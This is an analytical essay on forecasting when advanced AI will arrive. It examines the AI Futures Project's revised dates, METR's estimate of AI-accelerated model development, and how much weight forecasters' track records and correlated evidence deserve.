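For several equally noisy measurements of one quantity, statisticians have a convenient formula. If there are n of them and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they are worth

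n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent measurements. Three measurements with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.15, so the second and third add very little. Nobody knows the correlation between, say, Anthropic's staff polls and its benchmark index, but a forecaster can ask what single mistake would make both wrong. If she easily thinks of one, she should treat them as closer to one measurement than to two.

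The AI Futures Project's three methods for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive have this problem, because they share a model of capability growth. Their agreement in August was mainly evidence that Kokotajlo's separate guesses about the thresholds and starting values were consistent with one another, but he called the methods' answers independent and became somewhat more confident when they agreed.

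### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

*AI 2027* is the best case to study because its forecasters publish their reasons when they change their minds. By their own account, their dates got later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The milestone changes partway through the table. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

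| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project gave four reasons for the April change. It switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added three new models to the data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

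The shorter doubling time matters more than the lower threshold. In a plain exponential extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon, a horizon of three work years is nearly 14 doublings away. Shortening each doubling by a month and a half brings the date forward by about 21 months, and cutting the threshold to one work year brings it forward another six. The group's model has shrinking doubling times, so the true effects were smaller. The shorter doubling time came mostly from measurements, while the new threshold was a judgement about one model.

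Opus 4.6 also affected the date in two ways. Its measured horizon supported the faster trend, and its usefulness led Kokotajlo to lower the threshold that the trend has to reach. He can defend this, because how far the trend has come and how far it has to go are separate questions. But if the abilities that impressed him also raised the model's score on METR's tasks, he counted part of the evidence twice.

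In August the two authors' forecasts were still about as far apart as before, although they had been looking at the same data for years. A reader asked which milestones would settle the difference. One author agreed that the disagreement was worrying and said they should discuss it more. Three months later, both had moved their forecasts to 2027.

### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They called this estimate the single biggest influence on their new forecasts. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

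They reached the first of these dates in several ways:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, gives July or September 2027. This assumes no further acceleration.
- Extending the speedups that Anthropic's staff report, on an exponential curve, gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does at each level of autonomy gives late 2027.
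- Extending the growing amount of uplift that comes with each point on the capabilities index gives July or December 2027, depending on how much help AI was giving a year ago.

They also filtered their own model's simulated futures, each of which uses different values for the uncertain inputs. They kept only the futures in which AI's contribution to the speed of progress matches METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a smaller speedup in May 2026 makes the date later, because the speedup has to grow more slowly than it does in most of those futures.

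Filtering is Bayes' rule applied to simulations, and it works if at least some of them represent the world correctly. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 4% of runs reached a 1.7x speedup by November, and those runs had unusually aggressive inputs. If the real cause of the speedup was something the model lacks, such as a one-off gain from much better tools, the filter would still select the runs with the strongest feedback, and their forecasts for 2027 would be much too fast. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

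Some of the revision would survive if METR's estimate were wrong. The filtered model depends on that estimate completely, but the staff polls and the autonomy figures don't, and they give late 2027 to mid-2028, which would still be earlier than Lifland's old date. However, both come from Anthropic, as do the benchmark scores behind METR's estimate. If Anthropic is unusual, or was catching up with its rivals, several methods would be wrong together. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x, in line with Greenblatt's forecast for this year.

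Someone outside the group should also revise their date less than the group did. The group already held the compounding view, so the new evidence mostly changed its estimate of how soon the loop would take off. An outsider still has to judge whether there is a loop at all. If she thinks compounding and steady scaling are equally likely, and puts the chance of AGI by 2032 at 60% under compounding and 20% under steady scaling, her overall chance is 40%. A likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favor of compounding, about the most METR's estimate could justify, would raise that to 52%, and a ratio of 2 to 1 would raise it to 47%.

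### Objections to the revision

The first complaint is about the hidden evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence-explosion scenarios as saying METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is alarmed by the report, also wants more and better concrete evidence. An observer can allow for the missing evidence by discounting the result. In the example with four views, someone who is only 70% sure the measured speedup is real should give 70% weight to the answer if it is real (51%) and 30% weight to the answer if it isn't (29%). The result is 45%, still above the original 36%.

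Other objections concern the cause of the acceleration, not its measurement. METR's figure falls to 1.4x when it includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the acceleration probably comes from companies putting in money and other resources more quickly, but don't settle how much comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, so the two views may be compatible.

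Naam also calculates that the original *AI 2027* curve overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. If this gap stays constant, it merely delays the forecast date, as his smaller 33-fold gap does. At a four-month doubling time, the delay is about 27 months, which would push a 2027 date into 2029 or 2030.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but objects to its size. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. But he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks the authors should have revised their date months earlier, since the companies had been describing this acceleration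 all along.

The published figures support him on that last point. According to thezvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR's report. The figure with Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7x, and METR's was 1.9x. Someone who updated on each figure would have revised her forecast in steps, and METR's report would have surprised her less. Because all three figures came from overlapping data, she would also have had to avoid counting them as three separate confirmations.

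The reactions of prominent people need the same care. Mother Jones quotes alarmed statements by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Paul Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, and describes the people who share these worries as a small world. If they are reacting largely to one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

On balance, the move towards earlier dates looks justified, but the confidence in 2027 does not. The forecast would be more robust if Lifland stated now how a second assessment would change it. For example, if he said that a speedup of 1.3x in late 2027 would return his date to 2030, readers could see how much his present date depends on the first assessment.

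### What a good track record is worth

Another way to choose a date is to adopt the one given by whoever has been right lately. This is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to judge the arguments, but it works only if skill at forecasting the next year carries over to forecasting distant events.

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their promises to take one to three times as long as they said, so that six months became six to eighteen, would have done well. By that rule, a chief executive's forecast of AGI in two years would mean two to six years, although nobody has tested the rule over such a long period.

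Todd's own record shows how narrow the test was. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. He forecast 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were above his panel's average. He was more accurate about time horizons, but his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 looks too high. He says his slow forecasts were largely due to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

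Most of the questions therefore tested whether the post-2024 trend would last. Forecasters who expected it to last did well on nearly every question, and those who expected it to end did badly. These results are useful evidence about the trend, but ten correct answers here are closer to one success than to ten independent ones.

Forecasts were also poor on some of the questions that matter most to a long-range forecaster. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't finished checking the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. If the proof holds, people whose forecasts of benchmark scores were only somewhat too slow were wrong by decades about when AI would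 solve such a problem.

Epoch AI found that respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey were about equally accurate whether their AGI dates were early or late. Their errors went in both directions. They underestimated revenue and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", which it did. But they overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

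### The existential risk tournament

The best evidence on this question comes from a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began before ChatGPT. In 2022, it collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on 172 questions, ranging from the next year's technology to human extinction. Of these questions, 38 had resolved by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

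The institute found that people who expected catastrophe and people who dismissed it had been about equally accurate on those near-term questions. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. They gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% across three benchmarks and the question of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

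| AI question | Experts' probability of the outcome | Superforecasters' | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU benchmark | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this repeats the double-counting error. All four outcomes happened because language models improved faster than either group expected. A ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 is more reasonable.

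Even that may reward optimism rather than insight. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Different experts answered the climate and AI questions, so this doesn't show that the AI experts were merely lucky. But people who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and in these years the more optimistic forecasts about AI were more accurate.

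Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule either. Forecasters can therefore build a good short-term record by assuming that present trends will continue. People with rival views of AGI disagree mostly about when the trends will bend, upwards because AI improves itself or downwards because present methods stall, so a record from before any bend gives little evidence about which view is right.

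The tournament is limited evidence about AGI dates because its long-run questions were about catastrophe, which depends on how people respond to AI as well as on when it arrives, and most of its 38 short-run questions weren't about AI. A forecaster's accuracy on AI questions alone might better predict the AGI date they give. Testing this would require comparing people's accuracy over several years with the dates they gave at the start, and few panels have run long enough.

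Until then, a forecaster's record deserves modest weight, and more when her correct predictions came from the same reasoning as her AGI date. Predicting the November acceleration from a model of AI speeding up research supports that model's later outputs, whereas predicting high benchmark scores because scores usually rise is almost no evidence about 2035. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives AGI by 2032 a 60% chance while the second gives it 20%. A record that favours the first by 3 to 1, on questions that bear on her reasoning, would raise the observer's own estimate from 40% to 50%.

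The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.
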